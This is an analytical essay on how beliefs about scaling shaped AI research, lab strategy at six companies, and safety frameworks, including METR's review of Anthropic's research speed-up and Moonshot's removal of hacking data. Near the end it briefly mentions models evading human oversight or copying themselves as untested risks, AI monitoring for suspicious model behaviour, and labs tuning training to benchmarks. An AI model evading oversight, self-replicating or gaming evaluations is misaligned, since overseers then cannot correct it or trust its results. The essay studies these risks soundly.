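*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025) points out that most later surveys of AI researchers have asked how AI will affect society rather than what those researchers believe about the technology. One exception is a survey of 475 people that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence ran for a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). Of those surveyed, 67 percent worked mainly in academia and 19 percent in corporate research. The Decoder reports that 76 percent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.

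Respondents chose which of the report's 17 topics to answer questions on, so the results for each topic describe people who were interested enough to pick it. About 55 percent chose reasoning and 31 percent chose AI with a physical body. Among those who chose reasoning, 61.8 percent estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to come from symbolic AI.

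The heads of the leading labs said something very different. Fortune (2025) contrasted the survey with a blog post by OpenAI's Sam Altman, who wrote that systems pointing towards AGI were "coming into view". Fortune added that such predictions help justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing hardware.

Interviews offer some reasons for this gap. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. They were asked about whether AI will automate AI research rather than whether scaling will produce AGI, but the same divide appeared. Researchers at leading labs mostly saw a clear path of small improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas.

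The people interviewed explained the divide in several ways. One former lab researcher said that people inside the labs had watched old objections fail one after another. Lab researchers also said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the labs, and sceptics pointed out that labs have to impress investors. One PhD student said that anyone in a university who raises the idea of explosive progress risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Outsiders should give the labs' confidence some weight if it comes from seeing results early, but it is weak evidence about AI if it comes from who chooses to work there. Interviews with 25 of the 182 people invited can't show which explanation matters more.

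The metasurvey suggests that NLP researchers who doubted scale in 2022 probably thought they were more isolated than they were. The social pressure in these interviews runs the other way, with some academics in 2025 worried about saying that they took very rapid progress seriously.

Experts also disagreed widely about specific achievements. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts in a 2025 survey gave an 81 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave a 30 percent chance.

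### What the models did next

Later results went against several majority views in these surveys. Leading models now translate, summarise and answer questions without explicit representations of grammar, which half of the 2022 respondents thought some important problems would require. The AAAI respondents answered after the first reasoning models had appeared, so the "current approaches" they doubted already included reinforcement learning. By November 2026, a general-purpose language model had scored 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3.

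These results don't strictly refute either survey's majority on scaling. The 2022 statement covered practically every important problem and the rest of the century. The AAAI question depends on what counts as AGI and whether the labs' improved methods count as "current approaches". The view that the field focuses too much on scale is a judgement about priorities, so better large models alone can't disprove it. Even so, the sceptical majorities were a poor guide to how far large models would get in the next few years.

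Most NLP researchers rejected the scaling hypothesis, but they had little power to stop a few companies with enough money from acting on it. Large language models did not stall around 2022, which shows that a belief doesn't come true simply because most of a field holds it. If believing in the scaling hypothesis helped make it true, that effect must therefore have come mainly from the beliefs of people who controlled computing budgets.

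### Narrowing topics

Publication records cover far more researchers than any survey, and they don't depend on who chooses to respond. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger et al., 2020) measured the variety of topics in AI preprints. Variety grew when deep learning first spread, then stopped growing and may have begun to decline. Private companies worked on a narrower range of topics than universities and public bodies did. Elite American universities that often collaborated with companies also worked on a fairly narrow range, which suggests that smaller institutions were helping to maintain the variety.

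The change was much more abrupt after ChatGPT. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) tracks topics at five leading venues from 2017 to 2025. At one of them, papers on large language models rose from almost none to about 445 in 2025. Machine translation, once the leading topic there, had peaked around 2019 and then levelled off. The number of papers on narrower language tasks, such as correcting grammar, stayed flat while the venue grew, so their share fell. Topic rankings also changed suddenly at the other four venues after 2022. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits*, describe similar shifts across 77 computer science conferences.

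Another way to measure narrowing is to compare the vocabulary of papers. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) uses the Jensen-Shannon distance, which depends on how often each term appears in two papers, P and Q:

d(P, Q) = √(½·KL(P‖M) + ½·KL(Q‖M)), where M = (P + Q)/2

Here M is the average of the two papers' term frequencies, and KL(P‖M) is the sum of P × log₂(P/M) over all terms. The distance is 0 if each term has the same frequency in both papers and 1 if the papers have no terms in common. If each paper uses two terms equally often and they share one of those terms, the distance is 0.71.

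Papers that share a stock phrase such as "experimental results" will look related even when only their format is similar, so the researchers repeated the measurement without 105 such phrases. Variety in physics and mathematics papers hardly changed after 2022, but computer science papers became more alike. The researchers attribute this to computer scientists' long-standing habit of gathering around new areas, including deep learning and generative AI.

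### The argument that "bigger is better" reinforces itself

Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2025), in *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, argue that the preference for large models sustains itself. A few benchmarks define the state of the art, and increasing a model's size is a reliable way to set a new record on them. Reviewers then ask for experiments with large models, which cost more than most university groups can afford. These groups then depend on companies for computing power, and work that doesn't need large models gets less attention.

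The three researchers accept that scale is often useful but argue that the field overvalues it. They show that performance on many tasks levels off at modest model sizes. A model using about one gigabyte of memory outlines organs in medical images well. For data in tables, decision-tree methods predict better than neural networks and run much faster. In one study of epilepsy patients, simple statistical models predicted seizures as well as deep learning did.

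This is good evidence that many applications don't need large models, but it is much weaker evidence about the labs' main belief, which concerns general-purpose systems. A hospital may need only a small program to outline an organ, but we can't infer from that how large a model must be to write software and prove theorems as well.

Varoquaux and colleagues' account of self-reinforcement is plausible, but they don't measure how much each step matters. Reviewers can also have good reasons to ask for large experiments. The 2020 scaling rule was wrong partly because of distortions in very small models, and a method that works at small scale may fail at a larger one.

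The evidence on universities' dependence on companies is also mixed. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026), which covers AI preprints from 2021 to early 2025, found less collaboration between academia and industry than expected. University groups could still depend on companies by using their models without writing papers with them. The study does not show whether academic and industry researchers are also moving towards different topics.

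### Belief, cost and success in the same record

Companies' dominance in large models has explanations other than belief. Even a professor who fully accepted the scaling hypothesis couldn't have paid for a model the size of the ten largest in 2023. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) reports that companies produced all ten and that 70 percent of people with new doctorates in AI go straight into industry. It points to companies' money, computing power and private data.

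Another possible explanation is that researchers turned to language models after 2022 simply because the models had begun to work well. In a July 2026 keynote, summarised in Language Log's *Phil Resnik's ACL keynote*, the computational linguist Philip Resnik said the commercial success of language models had thrown the field out of balance, which he called a "success catastrophe".

The metasurvey makes the surge in papers weaker evidence of what researchers believe. In 2022, only 17 percent of respondents accepted the strong claim about scaling, yet language models soon dominated the field's conferences. Many researchers may have changed their minds when they saw ChatGPT. Others may have started studying language models without expecting scale to solve everything, and some of the new papers criticise these models. Counting papers by topic can't distinguish between these groups. The field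 was also narrowing before ChatGPT, as Klinger and colleagues found in 2020.

Random allocation could separate some of these causes. A funder could give university groups large amounts of computing time by lottery. If the winners moved to large models and the losers didn't, cost had kept the groups from using them. A conference could tell a random half of its reviewers to ignore model size. If those reviewers accepted more studies of small models than the other half did, at equal quality, a preference for large models had been influencing which research gets published.

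## How beliefs guided choices at six labs

The nearest substitute for such experiments is a comparison of well-funded labs whose leaders held different theories. Most of the testimony comes from executives, who often speak years after a decision and while raising money, so their statements from before a decision are better evidence than their later recollections.

### OpenAI

OpenAI has the clearest written record of a belief that came before a choice. The 2020 scaling study predicted gains from larger models, and a few months later the GPT-3 paper cited that study as a reason for the model's size. The bet could have failed, since GPT-3 was more than ten times larger than any earlier neural network and many people expected diminishing returns, according to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on the model. The essay's author was among those surprised when the gains continued.

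Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and worked on GPT-3. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said the word "scaling" had itself affected the industry. He called the word powerful "because it informs people what to do". A company can scale by buying more computers and collecting more text, whereas to do research it still needs an idea. Companies loved scaling, he said, because it was a "very low-risk way of investing your resources".

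If Sutskever is right, a manager didn't have to believe the scaling hypothesis to act on it, and only had to prefer a budget with a predictable return. This could plausibly lead to Barnesian performativity, because if most budgets go to scaling, the best models will be scaled-up ones. But his description fits the companies that followed GPT-3 better than it fits GPT-3 itself, which was not a low-risk project, since many people expected it to disappoint. He also now runs a company that raised money on the idea that scaling is no longer enough, so he has a reason to portray his competitors as unimaginative.

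OpenAI remained committed to investing in computation but later changed its mind about where to use it. It moved towards reinforcement learning (RL) with o1 and o3, and in 2026 its chief scientist again argued that pretraining was important.

### Anthropic

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was at OpenAI when he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which he dates to 2017. In *Dario Amodei*, from February 2026, Patel asked him what the scaling hypothesis means now that labs also scale reinforcement learning. Amodei said he still believed the document's claim that clever techniques matter very little compared with about seven factors. Four are the amount of computation, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, and the length of training. Another is an objective that can keep driving improvement at any scale, such as predicting text or reaching a goal.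 The last two concern numerical stability, which keeps a large training run from breaking down.

He recited this list from memory about nine years later, and his dates don't quite fit. He said GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote the document, but OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018. Either date is before GPT-2, so he still held the belief before the results that made it popular. He also said that when he first saw scaling work, in 2019, he thought it had only about a 50 percent chance of continuing, which he probably would have left out if he wanted to exaggerate his foresight.

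A bigger problem is that his hypothesis is hard to refute. Amodei says he has seen little that conflicts with it, but his list of seven factors is broad enough to fit most surprising results. Chinchilla overturned the accepted balance between model size and the amount of training text, but both were already on the list. Reasoning models came from a new training objective, and the objective was on the list too. The hypothesis does rule out a large gain from a clever method, but OpenAI's pretraining loss fell much faster in 2026 than extra hardware could easily explain. Amodei could reply that the new methods improved the data or the stability of training, but if every useful method counts as one of the seven factors, the hypothesis rules out almost nothing.

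A belief in scale doesn't determine how much computing power a lab buys. Anthropic and OpenAI share that belief, and several of the people who developed the theory behind it have worked at both, but the two companies took different financial risks. Amodei said in the same month that Anthropic was spending "somewhat less than some of the other players". In *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, taekim reports that OpenAI presented its lead in computing power to investors, and argues that Anthropic will probably suffer for underestimating demand. Yet in November 2026 Anthropic's best model outscored OpenAI's on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3.

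### Google DeepMind

DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, became famous for using RL to play games. Games suit RL because they have a clear result, so nobody has to grade the individual moves. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), Yann LeCun explains that the program plays to the end, checks whether it won, and then corrects its earlier estimates of how good each position was.

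凤凰网's *诺奖得主Hassabis，也要走了* (2026), a Chinese article that mixes reporting with industry rumour, describes DeepMind's old approach as picking a problem that people had failed to solve for decades, such as Go, StarCraft or protein structure, and concentrating on it until it was solved. This work was slow and expensive and brought in no revenue. But what a lab built is only indirect evidence of what its leaders believed. DeepMind's leaders may have thought that RL on games would lead to general intelligence, or they may have liked games because success was easy to measure and show to the public. OpenAI was also training RL systems on the video game Dota at the time.

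DeepMind's researchers were already taking language models seriously before ChatGPT came out. The lab announced Gopher in December 2021 and Chinchilla a few months later. Commercial pressure from ChatGPT then led more of the lab to work on language models. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain, and made the Gemini language models the priority. According to 凤凰网, Google needed a model for its search engine, its cloud business and an app that now has 950 million monthly users.

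In August 2026 DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis stepped down as head of the lab and became chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet (eNCA, *Google-parent Alphabet shakes up AI division*, 2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the lab's chief technology officer, took charge, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026). *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) links the restructuring to delayed models and several prominent departures. By then, Google's commercial needs probably explained the lab's choices better than any theory of intelligence did.

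The older belief in reinforcement learning has held up fairly well. Reasoning models learn from mathematics and code partly because an answer can be checked, much as a game can be won or lost. Self-play, in which copies of a program improve by competing with each other, has carried over less well. Sutskever thinks it develops only a narrow set of skills, such as strategy and negotiation, although he sees related ideas in systems where one model checks another's work for mistakes.

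### Meta

Meta funded work based on opposing beliefs about whether predicting text can lead to human-level intelligence. LeCun, its chief AI scientist until late 2025, thinks it can't. A language model can give a probability to every possible next word because the number of words is finite, but nobody can do the same for every possible next frame of a video, and most of the detail in a frame is unpredictable anyway. LeCun wants a system to learn a simplified description of a scene and predict at that level instead. He compares this to the gas law PV = nRT, which predicts a gas's pressure while ignoring where each molecule is.

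The result would be a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from the current state and a possible action. A planner could then use the model to search for a series of actions that leads to a goal, including in new situations. Meta's V-JEPA 2 was a step toward this.

LeCun said much of this while Meta was promoting language models. In March 2024, shortly before Llama 3 came out, he discussed the limits of models such as GPT-4 and Llama on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), saying that large language models "can't really reason and they certainly can't plan". This is better evidence of his beliefs than anything he has said since founding a competitor, because it went against his employer's interests and came long before he had a company of his own to promote.

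Yann LeCun's work on world models also had backing within Meta. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes a talk in Paris where he presented them as part of what Meta called advanced machine intelligence. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that he later said Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had supported the work. A separate organisation built Llama. LeCun took part in the debate over whether to publish Llama 2 but says he had no technical influence on the models, according to French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*. That claim serves his interests after Llama 4 disappointed people, but it fits how Meta had divided the work.

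Llama 4 came out in April 2025 and trailed its competitors. LeCun told the Financial Times that its benchmark results were "fudged a little bit", because the team had used different versions of the model for different tests, as The Decoder reports. In June Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and put its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new AI division. LeCun now reported to Wang, according to Fortune (2025). LeCun said that Meta's research lab was drawn into the Llama organisation's short-term aims and that there was talk of restricting what the lab could publish. He left Meta and started AMI Labs, which had raised about $1 billion by March 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

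After Llama 4 disappointed, Meta invested more in language models. This makes sense because Llama 4 had fallen behind other language models, not behind a world model, so the obvious conclusion was that Meta had built it badly. Llama's failure could have counted against building language models at all only if every other lab's models had also stalled, or if Meta had built a competitive world model.

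LeCun has narrowed his claim without changing his mind. In *Learning Abstractions*, he says that "pure" language models lack search, and that systems that generate many answers and select the best are no longer pure. The distinction is technically reasonable, but it means the success of such systems doesn't count against his claim.

### DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. In a May 2023 interview with 暗涌Waves, *The Madness of High-Flyer*, he said the company was not directly related to finance and described AGI as one of the hardest things his team could try next.

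Liang Wenfeng explained DeepSeek's technical strategy in July 2024, six months before R1 made the company famous. In ChinaTalk's translation, *Deepseek*, he estimates that the best Chinese labs needed twice as much computation as the best foreign ones because their model designs and training methods were weaker, and twice as much again because they learned less from their data, for a total of four times as much. Most Chinese companies copied the design of Meta's Llama and concentrated on applications. Liang thought this was sensible for a company that wanted a product quickly, but he believed a lab aiming for AGI with limited resources had to improve the model design.

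DeepSeek's V2 model, released in May 2024, used a new form of attention, the mechanism language models use to refer back to earlier text. Attention usually takes up a lot of memory. A young DeepSeek researcher thought of the new version, which needed only 5 to 13 percent of the usual memory, and a team spent months making it work. Together with a design that reduced the amount of calculation, this let DeepSeek charge about a seventh of the price of running Llama 3 and a seventieth of GPT-4 Turbo's. Its Chinese rivals soon cut their own prices. One AI researcher said most companies would have rejected the idea of changing attention before anyone tried it, because they lacked confidence.

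DeepSeek is the best evidence from any of the six labs that a belief changed what a lab built. Its efficiency could also have come from necessity, since Liang said that bans on advanced chips were the problem and that money never had been. But those bans applied to other Chinese companies too, and most of them still copied Llama. The comparison is imperfect because DeepSeek's owner didn't need it to make money quickly, while many rivals had products to sell.

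The savings may be smaller than DeepSeek suggested. Fortune (2025) reports that in January 2025 people in the industry doubted DeepSeek's claim that it had built its latest model for under $6 million. ChinaTalk cites an outside estimate that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, though the company had acknowledged only 10,000 older ones. DeepSeek's published designs and low prices are stronger evidence of savings, because other companies could study the designs and customers paid the prices.

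Liang described better model designs as a way to reach larger models with the chips he had, and never treated efficiency as an alternative to scale. He complained that Chinese companies treated the scaling law as they had treated Moore's law, waiting for improvements that other people had worked for generations to produce. He thought a scaling law continues only if someone keeps doing the engineering.

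Leaked minutes of an investor meeting, covered in ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, show that by July 2026 Liang was still putting nearly all of DeepSeek's resources into AGI and considered world models "irrelevant" to it. He now thought the main problem was getting models to keep learning after training, and he admitted that his team didn't know how to do this, which is unusual in a sales pitch. In 2024 he had no plans to raise money in the short term, but now he was seeking outside investment and preparing to list the company on a stock exchange.

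### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI). He told Patel that today's models generalise "dramatically worse than people", and that making them a hundred times larger would help but wouldn't transform them. He called 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and said the field was returning to an age of research. SSI acted on this by raising $3 billion and planning to build superintelligence without selling weaker products first.

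Sutskever argued that this is enough money to test a new idea. AlexNet needed two graphics chips, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. Larger companies also spend much of their computing power on serving customers, so the gap between their research computing and SSI's is smaller than the totals suggest. Patel replied that OpenAI reportedly spends $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, and that the transformer became standard only after it had kept working at larger and larger scales. Sutskever agreed about the transformer. So a small lab may be able to discover the next transformer but have trouble telling it apart from an idea that stops working at larger scales.

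SSI's results are hard to judge because Sutskever said it had made good progress but didn't describe any. Meta tried to buy the company in 2025, and after Sutskever refused, his co-founder left to join Meta. Patel suggested that someone who had seen major breakthroughs would have been unlikely to leave. Sutskever answered that the move had brought his co-founder a lot of money sooner, which is believable but leaves open whether there were any breakthroughs.

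Ilya Sutskever changed his mind about SSI keeping everything private until the end. He came to see gradual release as more important, because people can't imagine very powerful AI until they see it, and said this might change SSI's plans. He also thinks a researcher needs a conviction that "sustains you when the experiments contradict you", since a bug can make a sound idea appear to fail. Like the firmer prior in the slot-machine model, such a conviction keeps researchers working on a method after bad results, whether or not the method is good.

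### The dispute over training environments

Labs now build or buy large numbers of RL environments. Each one is a practice task with automatic scoring, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program and an instruction to produce a certain chart. A company that sells these environments to labs sponsored both of Patel's interviews.

Patel thinks this spending is hard to reconcile with the labs' confidence. Drawing on the RL researcher Richard Sutton, he argues that a system that learned as people do wouldn't need special practice to use Excel or a web browser. He asked Amodei why labs pay to teach models each tool in advance if models will soon learn new ones on the job.

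Amodei answered by comparing GPT-1 with GPT-2. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow collection of fiction, and as the model got better at that text, it didn't improve much on other kinds. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that people had linked to on Reddit, and the model began to do things nobody had taught it. When Amodei gave it a list of house sizes and prices, it continued the pattern, roughly as a simple statistical model would. He says RL is following the same path, from mathematics competitions to code to many other tasks. The main purpose of a spreadsheet environment is to add variety to the training rather than to teach Excel.

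This comparison has two weaknesses. GPT-2 also had more than ten times as many parameters as GPT-1, so the wider range of text can't fully explain its better results. And varied web text took labs almost no work to get, because millions of people had already written it, whereas someone has to design each RL environment and decide what it should cover. LeCun makes the related point that having experts write example answers gets extremely expensive, because there is no end to the questions people might ask.

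Sutskever suspects that labs choose many of their environments to get good benchmark scores when they release a model. That would explain why models do so well on tests and then make strange mistakes in ordinary work. He compares these models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, but has a less successful career than a talented classmate who practised for 100.

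Researchers could settle much of this by training copies of one pretrained model on 10, 100 or 1,000 environments, using the same total computation for each. They would then test every copy on newly written software absent from its training data. Suppose the copy trained on 10 environments completed 20 percent of the new tasks. If the copy trained on 1,000 completed 60 percent, despite practising each task far less, Amodei would be right that breadth produces general skill. If it completed 22 percent, and improved only on software like the programs it had practised with, Patel's doubts would look justified.

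The researchers should also count how many attempts each copy needs to learn a new program and compare this with people. Breadth could help a lot and still leave models much slower to learn than people. Amodei accepts that models need far more data than people do and calls this a real puzzle, but he guesses that it won't matter. He and Patel could therefore agree on the result of the first test and still disagree about whether labs are missing something fundamental.

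The evidence so far doesn't show whether training in many environments makes models better at learning in general or only at the tasks they practise. Labs that keep buying environments may just want reliable products, since even a model that learns quickly gets better at Excel with practice. Both theories predict higher benchmark scores when the environments resemble the benchmarks, so those scores don't settle the question. GPT-6 Astra's success at ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games looks like general learning, but only OpenAI knows how many similar games the model had practised on. If a lab's belief in broad training leads it to buy environments modelled on well-known tests, the scores will seem to confirm the belief whether or not the model has learned anything more general.

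### Why the labs' systems look alike

Despite these different theories, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek all ended up training large language models on text and improving them with RL. LeCun blames this on the labs hiring each other's engineers and chasing the same benchmarks, which he says leaves nobody able to risk a different approach. Sutskever said that scaling "sucked out all the air in the room", leaving more companies than ideas. He also thinks that pretrained models resemble each other because they learn from the same data, which would happen whatever their makers believed.

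Liang said that nobody on DeepSeek's V2 team had returned to China from abroad and that most were recent graduates or still finishing their doctorates. The company had no outside investors at the time. It still built a language model and then trained it with RL, so shared staff and investors can't be the whole reason that labs converged. Imitation is still a possible reason, because DeepSeek's researchers could read what American labs had published.

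A lab can't get a good model by copying a method that doesn't work. DeepSeek changed the parts of the design it thought were wasteful and kept the rest, which suggests that it was judging what it borrowed. The simplest explanation is that labs converged mainly because language models and reinforcement learning worked, and that imitation sped this up and left fewer people trying anything else. Beliefs seem to have had more influence on which lab moved first, as OpenAI did with model size and DeepSeek with attention, than on which methods the labs eventually adopted.

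The six labs' theories also overlapped. Anthropic's leaders brought theirs from OpenAI, and Liang wanted efficiency partly so that he could scale. LeCun and Sutskever, the strongest dissenters, both left the large companies where they had worked. Departures like these make the views within a lab more uniform even if nobody changes their mind.

Investors funded LeCun's dissent, but on a much smaller scale. AMI Labs raised $1 billion in its first round, one of the largest initial rounds for any start-up at the time, yet Meta's investment in Scale AI was about 14 times as large. LeCun expects the industry to recognise by early 2027 that it needs a different approach, a prediction specific enough to be proved wrong. If AMI Labs succeeds with so much less money, that will be strong evidence that the other labs overlooked something, but a failure would not settle whether the idea was wrong or the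 budget was too small.

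## What safety policies and laws assume about capabilities

Labs and governments also rely on theories of capability when they decide what counts as dangerous. A safety framework is a lab's published policy that ties precautions to what its models can do, or what it expects them to do. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. A framework specifies which abilities the lab will watch for and at what point it will respond, so a lab with a mistaken theory can fail to test for a danger.

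Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among the limitations of its safety argument that dangerous abilities "might change suddenly with scale". This is the disputed belief in emergence, and a lab that accepts it has to test each new model as though it knew little about the model.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic's framework, which the company describes as voluntary, has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains the two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the baseline pace of improvement, which Anthropic may either "observe or expect." AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

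On 10 November 2026, in a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had published its assessment of a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not consider to have met the threshold. Both statements can be true because the assessment covered a single model, while the filing was about the direction of the company's research.

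It makes sense to let an expectation trigger a precaution, because by the time benchmark scores show that progress has sped up, the research behind them is over. In October Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened, and a week later it added that this had already occurred. By the company's own account, a rule that required observing the acceleration first would have come too late.

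But outsiders can't check an expectation. Anthropic didn't specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, so no later result could clearly show that the expectation was wrong. Expecting too much acceleration is fairly harmless if it only brings precautions forward. But the same wording would let a less careful company report, just as vaguely, that it expected none.

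### METR's estimate of the pace

Five days before that filing, METR published its own estimate of how much Anthropic had sped up. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how, from August to October, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal measurements of its training runs and interviews with staff. Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year before, without saying that the estimate covered only well-specified tasks. Whether open-ended research has sped up as much is unknown.

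The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Its scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. That margin covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well.

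The apparent pace of progress also depends on which models are counted. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that there had been one jump and no lasting change of pace. Including the unreleased models makes that argument hard to defend. The baseline is uncertain too, because Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison.

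Anthropic's threshold also depends on the cause of the speed-up, so applying it requires estimating how fast the company would have moved without AI. A better training method invented by people would speed up progress without any automation of research. Epoch AI attributed an earlier acceleration to reasoning models. METR thought that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the speed-up in late 2025, but that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the increase by October 2026. At that share, if Anthropic's pace had doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times the old rate without AI.

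Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. The redacted material included forecasts for future models, and Anthropic based its announcement five days later on that kind of evidence.

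Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold on observed progress alone. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, also calculates how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. Suppose that the rate of new discoveries depends equally on labour L and on computing power for experiments K:

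rate ∝ √(L × K)

If K grows no faster than before, making discoveries 2.5 times as quickly requires 2.5², or about 6 times, as much labour. Cotra gives a range of 4 to 9 times, then raises her estimate to about 10 because the easier discoveries run out. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them 12 times faster. The match between 10 and 12 is suggestive but weak, because METR treated the polls as very loose evidence and Cotra's figure could easily be half or double.

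### What the August report left out

Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research by "less than a factor of 2". METR read the unredacted version, whose figures implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but "about 2" would have been more informative. According to Brinsa, Anthropic also wrote in the unredacted version that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2, although it thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low.

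METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe. It also says Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold by then, though most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

A sharp threshold made a small difference in judgement look large. The danger is the same at a speed-up of 1.97 as at 2.03, and neither METR nor Anthropic could measure the speed-up that precisely. The threshold mattered because Anthropic had attached commitments to it, including a plan to record critical AI development work and have AI search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models.

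### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

A lab also has to choose which abilities to treat as dangerous. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, autonomous action, and persuasion. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion, and its main list became biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

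Under the revised framework, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either sudden or impossible to undo. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI decided that persuasion didn't meet these criteria and that much of the problem needed society-wide solutions. It kept its rules against political manipulation and continued to investigate influence campaigns that used its products.

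This division of labour is defensible. A lab can test before release whether a model helps someone attack a computer, but it can't run an election twice to see whether the model changed the result. However, the criteria favour dangers that arrive as a single event over those that build up across millions of conversations. Requiring a risk to be measurable can also keep it excluded, because a lab has less reason to develop tests for a danger it doesn't track, and without good tests the danger continues to fail the requirement.

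In this case, people outside the company kept producing evidence. A December 2025 study in *Science* by Hackenburg and colleagues covered 19 models and nearly 77,000 people. Some kinds of post-training made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and some instructions made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. Both had more effect than making a model larger or tailoring its arguments to the individual, and the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. A lab that expected danger to come mainly from size could easily have missed these effects.

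Public benchmarks have much larger gaps. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi et al., 2025) sorted about 195,000 benchmark questions by the risks that European regulators want developers to assess. More than half of the questions tested whether models make things up. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own.

Counting questions somewhat exaggerates the problem, because testing whether a model can copy itself takes a few long tasks rather than thousands of short questions. Labs and evaluators such as METR run such tests. But a small developer that relied on popular benchmarks would learn a lot about its model's factual errors and nothing about these other dangers.

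### Moonshot removes its hacking data

Before releasing the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model for anyone to download, the Chinese lab Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data to keep the model from learning to help with them. Moonshot believed that an ability comes from data about that ability, and it tested this belief by also training a version with the material left in.

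*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot's models got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as post-training grew. Moonshot traced this to security material in the mid-training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning, so it removed both and kept general programming. It then tested versions with and without the security training on recently disclosed flaws in real software, with three attempts per flaw.

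Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the version with the hacking data solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, compared with 81 percent for the released version and 33.3 percent for the earlier Kimi K3. Removing the data doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but undid only a sixth of the improvement over K3. Allowing three attempts per task makes the difference between the two versions look slightly smaller than it would with one. If all tasks were equally hard and attempts were independent, the success rate on a single attempt would have fallen from 54 to 43 percent.

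Most of the hacking skill therefore remained despite the filter. It may have come from general programming ability, or the filter may have missed relevant material. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. Moonshot did learn that its precaution was much weaker than the theory behind it would suggest, and few labs publish comparisons that could reflect this badly on them.

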